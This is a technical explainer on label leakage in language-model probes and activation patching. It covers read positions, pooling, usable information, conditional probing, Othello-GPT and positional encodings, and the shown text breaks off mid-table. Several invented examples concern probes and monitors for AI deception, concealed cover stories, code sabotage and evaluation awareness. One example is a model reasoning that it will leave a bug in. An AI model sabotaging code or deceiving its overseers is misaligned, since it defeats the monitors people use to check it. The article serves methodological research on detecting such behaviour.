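# Label leakage through the choice of token position in language-model probes and activation patching

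## How activations are read at chosen tokens

A large language model splits text into small pieces called tokens. For each token, at each stage of its computation, it produces a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Researchers read activations to find out what information a model has extracted from its input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for some label. A 300-token conversation yields 300 activations at every stage, so researchers have to choose which ones to give the probe. Label leakage through token position occurs when that choice itself carries information about the label. The probe can then score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect. Activation patching, which overwrites an activation and measures the change in the model's output,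 requires the same choice and has a version of the same problem.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole short word, sometimes a punctuation mark or part of a longer word. The model turns each token into a vector, and each layer in turn reads from that vector and adds its output back. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. From here on, an activation is this vector for one token at one layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 21-token chat gives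 a researcher 672 activations to choose from.

Layers contain MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) and attention heads. An MLP transforms the vector at one token without using the vectors at other tokens. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. In models that generate text, attention is causal, meaning that a head working at a given token reads only from that token and the ones before it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). An activation can therefore hold information only about its own token and earlier ones. Because only the activations at the last token can draw on the whole input, Kulumba and colleagues look there for any computation that depends on all of it.

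The starting vector can also encode the token's position in the sequence, so an activation may carry position information before the first layer runs. Many newer models supply position inside the attention heads instead, so how much of it ends up in the activation has to be measured.

Software converts a conversation into a single sequence of tokens before the model processes it. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that each message has a role (system, user or assistant), and that a chat template adds control tokens to mark where each message starts and who is speaking. These tokens differ between models, including two in the guide that share a base model.

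### Probes and their scores

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes the score *w·h + b* from an activation *h*, where *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant. The researcher fits *w* and *b* to labeled examples so that positive examples score high and negative ones low, without changing the language model. The researcher then scores examples held out from training.

Many papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.6 and two honest replies score 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can't explain why the examples were ranked that way.

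### One transcript, token by token

The table shows an exchange in which a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and a model replies in one sentence. It presents the text as the model receives it, using a template in the style of the Qwen models. It counts every word as one token, which a real tokenizer would not always do, and describes the control tokens in words.

| Index | Token | Segment | Usual name as a read position |
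|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a turn | template | |
| 2 | role name: user | template | |
| 3 | line break | template | |
| 4 | What | user message | |
| 5 | is | user message | |
| 6 | the | user message | |
| 7 | capital | user message | |
| 8 | of | user message | |
| 9 | Connecticut | user message | |
| 10 | ? | user message | last content token of the user message |
| 11 | marker that closes a turn | template | end of turn |
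| 12 | line break | template | |
| 13 | marker that opens a turn | template | |
| 14 | role name: assistant | template | role marker |
| 15 | line break | template | last template token before the reply |
| 16 | The | reply | first reply token |
| 17 | capital | reply | |
| 18 | is | reply | |
| 19 | Hartford | reply | exact answer token |
| 20 | . | reply | last content token of the reply |
| 21 | marker that closes a turn | template | last token |

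A read position is the token whose activation goes to the probe, and the selection rule is the procedure that finds it in each example. "The end of the user message" could describe two rules, one that picks the question mark at position 10 and one that picks the closing marker at position 11. Sometimes the choice between nearby tokens hardly matters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers when it has to pick between two. On Google's Gemma-3-27B, probes at the end of turn, the role marker and the last template token gave correlations with the model's preferences within 0.01 of each other, while probes on an average over the task text did visibly worse.

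In other cases, moving the reading position by a few tokens makes a large difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies choices between quick small rewards and slow large ones in Qwen3-4B. It plots the activations at four template tokens (11 to 14 in the table). The activations for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the closing marker but were cleanly separated at the role name. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so the difference must come from information that attention moved into them.

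At position 15, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of the reply. If the prompt forces a one-word answer, that distribution is the model's answer, and position 15 is the answer-prediction position. In the table, however, the reply begins with "The". The model predicts "Hartford" at position 18 and receives it as input at position 19. A researcher who wants the activation at the stated answer but reads position 18 by mistake gets the activation that predicts the answer instead.

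The term for the token at 19, "exact answer token", comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). Exact answer tokens are those that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. Orgad and colleagues use another language model to find them. They also point out that reading activations before the reply has a limit, because when the model can sample both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the activation at 15 is identical for both.

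The term "last token" is ambiguous. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) describes a pipeline that strips the closing marker and any final period, so that the last token is part of the answer itself; in the table, this moves the read from position 21 to position 19. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the last token in a "detection mask", a list of the tokens that count. A bug can also duplicate the start marker for some models if software applies a template that already contains one and then tokenizes the result with default settings. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that, with this bug, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Fixing the bug changed both the score and the choice of layer.

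A pooling rule combines activations or scores from several tokens into one. For the reply above, the mean is the average of the five scores at tokens 16 to 20, and the maximum is the largest of them. With a linear probe, averaging the activations first gives the same result as averaging the scores, but for the maximum the order matters. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a mean dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens, whereas a maximum keeps it but reacts more to outliers. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that attention probes fired too often on long inputs, and proposed replacing the weighted average with a maximum.

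No pooling rule is best on every dataset. The research group EleutherAI found that mean probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. Its attention probe also has a learned bias that depends on the token's index, so the classifier uses position by design. Changing the pooling rule after training can also reduce performance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC of a direction fitted at the last token fell when the test took the maximum over all tokens.

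### Activation patching

Probing only reads. Activation patching intervenes, and in its standard form it takes three runs. The model that Kulumba and colleagues study switches from English to French when a certain nine-token Latin phrase appears. A clean run contains the phrase, and the researchers save its activations. In a corrupt run they replace the phrase with noise, so the output stays English. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that they overwrite one activation with its saved clean counterpart. The layer and token of that activation make up the patching site. The result is a percentage:

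Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) × 100

LD is the model's average raw score for a set of French tokens minus its average for a set of English ones. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run, patching the site recovers 50% of the effect. The patch can also go the other way. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), pasting clean activations into a corrupt run shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupt ones into a clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it.

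Patching requires the tokens in the two runs to line up, which is one reason Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose a model that writes no reasoning text before its answer. Even with aligned tokens, a patch may transfer position as well as content. Gilg and colleagues copied the end-of-turn activation from a prompt that listed two tasks in the opposite order, and the model's choice flipped about 84% of the time in one set of prompts. The choice still flipped about 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so part of what the patch transferred was a position in the list, regardless of which task was there.

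### Four routes from the choice of token to the label

The examples here are invented, and real datasets often combine several of these routes.

The token index at which activations are read may differ between the classes. Suppose a probe is applied to the last token of honest and deceptive replies, and the deceptive replies are longer because they include a cover story. The activations then come from around token 40 in the honest class and token 120 in the deceptive class, so any information about position in the activations predicts the label. Pooling over the reply does not remove the difference, because a maximum over 120 scores has more chances to be high than a maximum over 40.

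Even when a probe reads the same token index in every example, the token at that index can differ. For example, a test for flattery might have the user state something false and ask the model to confirm it. If every flattering reply starts with "Yes" and every candid one with "No", a probe on the first reply token could reach an AUROC of 1.0 before the first layer has run, because the two words have different embeddings.

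The two classes may differ in segment or template even when the token and its index match. For example, harmful requests might come from a test suite that puts a system message before each prompt, and harmless ones from chat logs without one. If the researcher trims all inputs to equal length and reads activations at the role marker before the reply, both classes have the same token at the same index. But attention can carry information about the system message to that position, and the probe can learn to use it.

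Finally, the text up to the read position may already state the answer. Suppose a researcher wants to detect an intention to sabotage code and reads the activation at the last token of the model's reasoning. If the reasoning in the positive examples contains a sentence like "I'll leave the overflow bug in", that information is available at the read position, and the probe may only be detecting keywords. Whether this counts as leakage is more debatable than it is for length, because the sentence is real evidence of the intention. The probe's score is misleading if a researcher presents it as evidence that the probe detects something the text does not show. A null-input control, which replaces the content with filler but keeps positions and format, can reveal leakage through length and format but not through what the text says.

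### Predicting a label and representing a property

A held-out AUROC measures fairly directly how well the score predicts the label in use on data built the same way. Whether the model represents the property is a separate question, and the two answers can differ for two reasons.

Work on evaluation awareness asks whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and often uses the source of the prompt as the label. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) object that this scheme counts a benchmark question as an evaluation even when the model treats it as an ordinary request. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognizes a test, and used the sign as the label. Ten linear probes did not consistently beat chance at predicting it. They had fitted the probes to the original model and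 then applied them to the retrained one, so some of the failure may come from the transfer.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the common view that high probe accuracy shows a property can be recovered from the activations but leaves open whether the model depends on it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives three conditions for a model to represent a feature: the activation must correlate with the feature, the model must use that information to succeed at its task, and it must be possible for the model to get the feature wrong. A probe tests only the correlation. Testing the other two conditions requires interventions, such as removing the information and checking whether performance drops.

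*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, adds an intermediate step. "Weak decodability" means that a probe works on new data from the same distribution. "Strong decodability" means that the same probe, without retraining, still works after the researcher changes the inputs in ways that change the property. A probe that relies on length can easily pass the weak test but should fail the strong one, provided the changes break the link between length and label.

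How well a probe decodes information can differ from how much the model uses it. The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.946 on Qwen-3.5-122B and 0.874 on Gemma-3-27B. But adding the probe's direction to the activations shifted Gemma's choices by 0.94 on a probability scale and Qwen's by only 0.06, though the Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. In the language-switching model of Kulumba and colleagues, probes for French detect almost nothing at the last token through much of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting that token at any layer abolishes the switch. The corruption also damages the model's general abilities, so the test is not specific to language switching, but it is enough to show that a low probe score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

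## Why a label-dependent read position leaks the label

Let Y be the label, T the index of the token that a researcher reads in a given example, and h_T the activation at that token. The label leaks if two conditions hold. First, T depends on Y, as it does when deceptive replies run longer than honest ones and the researcher always reads the last token. Second, T can be computed from the activation, so g(h_T) = T for some function g. We assume the second condition here, but how well real activations meet it has to be measured.

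For any rule r that predicts the label from the index T alone, such as "call the reply deceptive if its last token comes after index 43", a probe that computes r(g(h_T)) makes the same predictions. The best probe therefore does at least as well as the best such rule. This argument doesn't depend on what the text says, so the probe could still match the rule if the researcher replaced every word with the same filler and kept the lengths.

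The probe must be able to compute r(g(h_T)). A linear probe can do this easily if the projection of the activations onto some direction rises steadily with T, because a threshold on that projection is then a threshold on T. It is harder if, for example, the positive examples are the shortest and longest ones, because no single threshold on T separates them from the negative examples.

A common check on probes does not catch this leak. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only learn by memorizing words. They compared accuracy on this control task with accuracy on the real one. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about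 the activations. A probe that reads position would pass this check with a wide gap between the two scores, because position helps it predict the real label but is of little use for memorizing random word labels.

### Selection rules that know the label

The same problem arises in research on explaining classifiers, where a method picks out the few input features that supposedly drove a prediction. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe a method that selects a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair color when a cold is likely. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, yet anyone who sees which one the method selected can diagnose the patient as well as someone with the full record. In their definition, a selection encodes the label if, for selected features v with values a,

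Y is not independent of the event "the method selected v", given x_v = a.

If we replace features with activations, the event becomes "the researcher read token v". Puli and colleagues give the classifier both the selected values and their indices, but a probe usually receives only a vector. The argument above needs its second condition because the probe has to recover the index from that vector.

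Such selections occur in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that jointly trains one network to select pixels from an image and another to classify the image from those pixels. With only one pixel selected per image, the pair classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit, but the first network had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's location.

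How much the read position can leak depends on whether the rule that selects it uses the true label or only the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that a selection made with the true label can predict that label better than the entire input does, which a selection made from the input alone cannot do on average. In an extreme case, we could assign labels to random text by coin flip and then read token 5 in the positive examples and token 50 in the negative ones. A probe that can tell the two positions apart would have an AUROC of 1.0, even though the text contains no information about the label.

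Anyone can apply the rule "read the last token" to a new transcript. To apply "read the sentence where the model lies", someone must already know which transcripts contain a lie, and then pick some other sentence in the honest ones. Nobody has those labels in practice, so a score obtained with the second rule may not be achievable there.

A selection rule that doesn't use the label can still add information beyond the values it selects. In another example from Puli and colleagues, the input is three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. The rule selects a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. Given only that a is 1, the chance that the label is 1 is 70%. Given also that the rule selected a, the chance rises to 90%, because the selection reveals that c is 1.

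### A six-token difference in length

Suppose the index of the last token is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 in both classes, with a mean of 40 for honest replies and 46 for deceptive ones. The difference between a random deceptive index and a random honest one is then normal with mean 6 and standard deviation √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.49. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

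AUROC = Φ(6 / 8.49) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A six-token gap is about the length of a short clause, and few readers would notice it when looking through the data. With the same spread, other gaps give:

| Difference in mean index | AUROC from position alone |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.50 |
| 3 tokens | 0.64 |
| 6 tokens | 0.76 |
| 12 tokens | 0.92 |
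| 18 tokens | 0.98 |

The label can leak even if the activation encodes the index imprecisely. If the probe recovers T with a normal error whose standard deviation is also 6, the standard deviation within each class rises to 8.49 and the AUROC falls only to 0.69.

Subtracting position's AUROC from the probe's can understate how much the content contributes. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 and position alone scores 0.76. Suppose also that the probe combines position optimally with a second signal from the content, which is also normal with equal spread in the two classes and is independent of position within each class. The squared separations (difference in means divided by standard deviation) then add. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a squared separation of 1.42, of which position supplies 1.00. The remaining 0.42 comes from the content signal, which would score 0.68 on pairs of replies with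 the same index. That is weak, but stronger than the 0.04 difference in AUROC suggests.

### Maximum pooling without any signal

Length can also leak when the activations say nothing about position. Suppose a probe gives every token an independent random score from one continuous distribution, the same for both classes, and the researcher takes the maximum over each reply. Deceptive replies have 200 tokens and honest ones 20. Put one of each together and consider all 220 scores. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the highest one falls in the deceptive reply with probability

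200 / (200 + 20) ≈ 0.91.

That is the AUROC, and it does not depend on the shape of the distribution. For the replies of 120 and 40 tokens in the earlier cover-story example, the formula gives 0.75.

Neighboring tokens in real text have correlated scores, but this correlation does not necessarily reduce the leak. If scores came in blocks of ten identical values, the longer reply would have 20 blocks and the shorter one 2, and the longer reply would still have the higher maximum with probability 0.91. That probability would fall if all the tokens in a reply also shifted up or down together, because a short reply could then score high throughout.

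Reply length affects an alarm with a fixed threshold just as much. If each token has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a 20-token reply sets off the alarm 18% of the time and a 200-token reply 87% of the time.

Taking the mean instead removes this advantage, but the spread of the means still depends on length. With standard normal scores, the means of long and short replies are both centered on zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. However, the standard deviation of the means is 0.22 for short replies and 0.07 for long ones. A threshold at 0.3 would flag about 9% of the short replies and practically none of the long ones.

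### The information left over after position

In the single-token case, the quantity a researcher usually wants is how much the activation tells about the label once the index is known. In information theory this is a conditional mutual information:

I(h_T; Y | T) = I(h_T, T; Y) − I(T; Y).

The first term on the right is the information that the activation and the index together give about the label, and the second is the information that the index gives alone. If the activation determines the index, the first term equals I(h_T; Y), so the information available to an ordinary probe is the sum of I(T; Y) and the wanted quantity. In the six-token example with balanced classes, I(T; Y) is about 0.16 bits out of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. If the classes never share an index, T determines Y, and the wanted quantity is zero whatever the model represents.

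Mutual information is awkward for studying probes, though, because it doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. An activation computed from a text also can't have more information about the label than the text itself, which makes it hard to say what the model's computation has achieved. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure only the information that a given set of predictors, V, can use. They call V a predictive family. For a linear probe, V is the set of linear classifiers that output probabilities.

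Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for each label. It must also accept a null input, written ∅, which stands for having no input at all. The definitions are:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, where V is the family of allowed predictors. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor can ignore its input, for example by setting weights to zero, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a restricted V, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message. V-information is also easier to estimate from a finite sample than mutual information, and Xu and colleagues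 prove error bounds that tighten with more data and simpler families.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned this into a procedure for text. They train one model on the real inputs and another on inputs replaced by an empty string, then compare the log-probabilities that the two give to the correct labels on held-out data. The second model can only learn how common each label is. They also define a version for single examples:

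PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the model trained on empty strings and g′ the model trained on real inputs. A negative value means that the example would have been better served by the base rate.

In the six-token example, the two normal curves put the probability of deception at 88% for a reply that ends at index 55. If the reply is deceptive, the index alone gives a PVI of 1 + log₂ 0.88, or about 0.82 bits.

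The null input in these definitions is an empty string, which has no positions to read. The null-input control described earlier keeps the positions, so its filler of 40 or 46 tokens still carries T. A researcher who compares a probe with the empty-string model therefore counts position as part of the activation's usable information, and can remove at least some of position's contribution by comparing the probe with one trained on length-preserving filler instead.

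### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to several inputs. They contrast two ways of comparing a representation φ(X) with a baseline B. The usual way trains a probe on each and subtracts the scores, which estimates

I_V(φ(X) → Y) − I_V(B → Y).

Their alternative trains one probe on the baseline and the representation joined together, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. With log-probability as the score, the difference estimates

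I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)).

Setting φ(X) = h_T and B = T gives the usable counterpart of I(h_T; Y | T). Suppose the label has 1 bit of entropy, a probe on the index has an average loss of 0.84 bits, and a probe on both the index and the activation has an average loss of 0.75 bits. The activation then adds 0.09 bits of usable information about the label beyond what the index provides. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same conditional quantity to remove the contribution of chosen attributes from a dataset.

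Subtraction and conditional probing give different results when the baseline contains information that the representation lacks. For example, suppose an activation has 0.10 bits of usable information about deception and no information about its index, in a dataset where the index provides 0.16 bits about deception. Subtraction gives −0.06, which looks like a failed probe, while conditional probing gives a figure close to 0.10. Hewitt and colleagues found a smaller difference in ELMo, an older language model, using word identity as the baseline. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was a loss of word identity.

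Conditional V-information can't be negative in theory, but an estimate from held-out data can be, especially when a probe fits thousands of weights to a few hundred examples. When the baseline is a token index T, the result also depends on how T is encoded for the probe. A linear probe given the index as one number can use only a steady trend. If the label instead depended on whether the index was odd or even, that probe would miss the pattern, and an activation that encoded it would seem to carry information about the content. Giving each index its own input variable fixes this case but requires fitting more weights.

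### When conditioning on position misleads

Conditioning on T can create an association between the activation and the label when both the label and some unrelated feature of the content affect T. Statisticians call such a variable a collider because two causal arrows point into it.

Suppose half of the replies are deceptive and half are about a complicated topic, independently of each other. Every reply has 40 tokens, plus 20 if it is deceptive and another 20 if the topic is complicated. The activation at the last token encodes only that token's index and the topic.

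| | Simple topic | Complicated topic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
| Deceptive | 60 tokens | 80 tokens |

Across all replies, topic is independent of deception. Among the 60-token replies, it predicts deception perfectly, because a reply on a simple topic reaches that length only if it includes a cover story. Across all replies, position alone has an AUROC of 0.875, a linear probe with both the index and the activation reaches 1.0, and I(h_T; Y | T) is 0.5 bits. A researcher following the formula would conclude that the activation adds 0.5 bits of information about deception, even though it supplies only the topic.

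Matching the classes on length has the same effect. If the researcher kept only the 60-token replies, a position-only classifier would fall to chance while the probe still scored 1.0, and this would look like strong evidence for a deception feature.

The half bit is real in the sense that topic and length together predict deception on new replies produced in the same way, and a monitor could use them. But it doesn't show that the model represents deception. Conditioning on the topic as well would reduce the activation's contribution to zero, but that requires knowing which features of the content affect length, and there may be many. A safer approach is to choose T so that the label can't influence it, for instance by reading at a fixed index in every example. Even then, the activation may contain other differences in format between the classes.

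### Disc color in a model that plays Othello

Othello is a board game where two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip the discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model, Othello-GPT, trained on sequences of legal moves. Each move is one token, so the read position is the move number. Li and colleagues trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only modestly better than on a network with random weights, while nonlinear probes reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

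The difficulty came from the label. The model predicts moves for both players, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. On odd moves black is "mine", and on even moves white is. Their accuracies, at the best layer for each probe, were:

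| Classifier | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state for that square and move number | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first row is a position-only baseline. Always guessing "empty" is about 53% accurate, according to Li and colleagues, and the baseline does better in part because the board fills up as the game goes on.

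The linear probe struggled because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 on odd moves and −1 on even ones. A disc is black when m·p is +1. Suppose a linear score αm + βp + c is positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases (m and p both +1, or both −1) add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so even a probe with perfect access to both m and p can't compute the color linearly.

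Conditional probing with a linear family also has a limit here, because a linear probe given both p and the activation cannot multiply them. The method would find almost no information in the activation about whether a disc is black or white, even though the activation determines the color once the move number is known. Training a separate probe for each parity avoids the problem. Nanda did this in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* and got near-perfect accuracy. The probe for odd moves was almost the negative of the probe for even moves, so averaging over all moves largely cancels the signal.

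Here, position hid a linear representation from one probe rather than inflating a score, while the nonlinear probe probably succeeded by using that representation. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe extracted "mine or yours" and whose turn it was, then combined the two. If so, the probe partly computed absolute color itself. An intervention supports the view that the model represents color relative to the current player. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

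## Measurements of what a position adds to an activation

A read position leaks the label only if a probe can recover the token's index from the activation, at least roughly. The accuracy of this recovery depends on how the model represents word order, which varies between models.

### Absolute and rotary encodings

Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn one vector for each index and add it to the token's embedding. The starting activation at index 40 is *e* + *p*₄₀, where *e* depends only on the token and *p*₄₀ depends only on the index.

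Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which add nothing to the activation and act inside the attention heads. A head computes a query vector *q* for the token it is working at and a key vector *k* for each token it can read from. The dot product of query and key is the attention logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is a sum of further vectors, the values, multiplied by these weights. RoPE rotates the query at index *i* and the key at index *j* by angles proportional to their indices, which gives

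(R_i q) · (R_j k) = q · (R_{j−i} k).

Rotating two vectors by the same extra angle does not change their dot product, so for a given query and key the attention logit depends only on the distance between the two tokens. On this description alone, a rotary model should be unable to distinguish index 40 from index 46.

### Index probes on encoders

The description nearly holds in one setting. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer encoders that differed in how they received position information, then fitted linear probes to predict each token's index in 512-token documents. An encoder processes each token using the tokens on both sides of it, and it is trained to fill in masked words. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the index that the probe explains.

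| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned bias for relative distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Indices spread evenly over 512 tokens have a standard deviation of about 148, so an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, and an R² of 0.32 to one of about 122 tokens. A weak regression also pulls its predictions toward the middle, and stretching them back to the true scale raises the second error to about 215 tokens. In the earlier example with a six-token difference in length, exact knowledge of the index gave an AUROC of 0.76. With normally distributed errors of 15 and 215 tokens, the AUROC would be about 0.60 for the absolute encoder and 0.51 for the rotary one. Larger gaps are easier to detect.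 If replies end around token 40 in one class and token 120 in the other, the AUROCs are about 1.00 and 0.60. A probe trained directly on the label could do better, because it only has to be accurate over the range of indices in its own dataset.

The amount of position information in an activation also depends on the layer. The absolute encoder lost most of its position information at the last layer. Lequeu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, since predicting a masked word pushes the final activation to hold information about words. They also trained a version of their own architecture whose prediction step also read the part of the activation set aside for position, and position information still faded at the last layer.

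Not all rotary models carry little position. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because they lack one source of position that text-generating models have, but larger rotary models can build up absolute position even without that source. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) examines image models in which every patch can attend to every other, and traces their absolute position to attention anchored at the edge of the image. Removing the rotations reduced position probes to chance on all four rotary models.

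### How absolute position returns in decoders

In decoders, the models that generate text, a causal mask stops each token from reading later ones, and this mask is enough to reveal a token's index. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained decoders with no position encoding. They then trained a small neural network on each layer to predict a token's index among 1,024. The predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but they could locate tokens within four layers. By the middle of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they were about as accurate as on a model with learned absolute embeddings. Accuracy was highest near the start of the sequence and fell later on. Encoders, which have no causal mask, failed to learn the language without position encodings, with a perplexity (a measure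 of prediction error) of 147 against about 4 for encoders with them.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe can recover position even from a decoder with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and does so better when the decoder has more layers. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) reports that nearby tokens have more similar activations than distant tokens in both trained and untrained models, a pattern that could encode position.

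*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism for rotary decoders, in two parts.

The first is the softmax, which turns logits into weights by dividing by a sum with one term for each token the head can read. Under a causal mask, that sum has 5 terms at the fifth token and 100 at the hundredth, so the weights depend on the token's index even if every logit depends only on the distance between tokens.

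The first token can read only from itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Software for Llama and Mistral models puts the same start marker there every time. Ruscio and colleagues found that the first token's activation had a standard deviation of exactly zero across eight prompts at every layer they measured. The activation was also about 14 times as large as a typical one. Many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token, so later tokens all read the same fixed signal from it.

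A simplified head shows how the two combine. Suppose it gives equal logits to all the tokens it can read, and let *v* be the value vector of the start marker. The output at the *n*th token then contains *v*/*n*, whatever the words in the text are. In units of *v*, this component is 0.200 at the fifth token and 0.167 at the sixth, but 0.025 at the 40th and 0.022 at the 46th. Between the 100th and 101st it changes by only about 0.0001. The head adds its output to the activation, so a probe that measures the component along *v* can estimate the token's index precisely at the start of the text but poorly later on.

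Qwen models don't automatically add a start marker, so the first token of a plain-text prompt is its first word. Ruscio and colleagues varied that token and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. For two heads in an early layer, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output. If the positive examples in a plain-text dataset tend to start with a different word from the negative ones, that difference could affect the activations read at every later position. A chat template removes this risk because it starts every conversation with the same token.

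Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue instead that the causal mask favors early tokens without simulating a position encoding. They prove that in simplified, attention-only networks, the context of every token converges on the first token as layers accumulate. The dispute is about what the model gains from the mask, and a probe can exploit a bias that varies with the token index just as well as a position encoding.

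### The size of the leak in attention

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position reaches the attention logits in 256-token passages from Wikipedia. For pairs of tokens *i* and *j*, they first predicted the logit from the distance alone, with a separate free value for each distance. They then added the two indices as predictors. The leakage is the gain in explained variance:

ΔR² = R²(distance, i and j) − R²(distance).

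Averaged over heads, it was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B, so the indices explain less than 2% of the variance beyond what distance explains. Some heads leak far more, up to 0.24 in Mistral. Most of the leakage comes from the first 25 or so tokens:

| Index of the reading token (from 0) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
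| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
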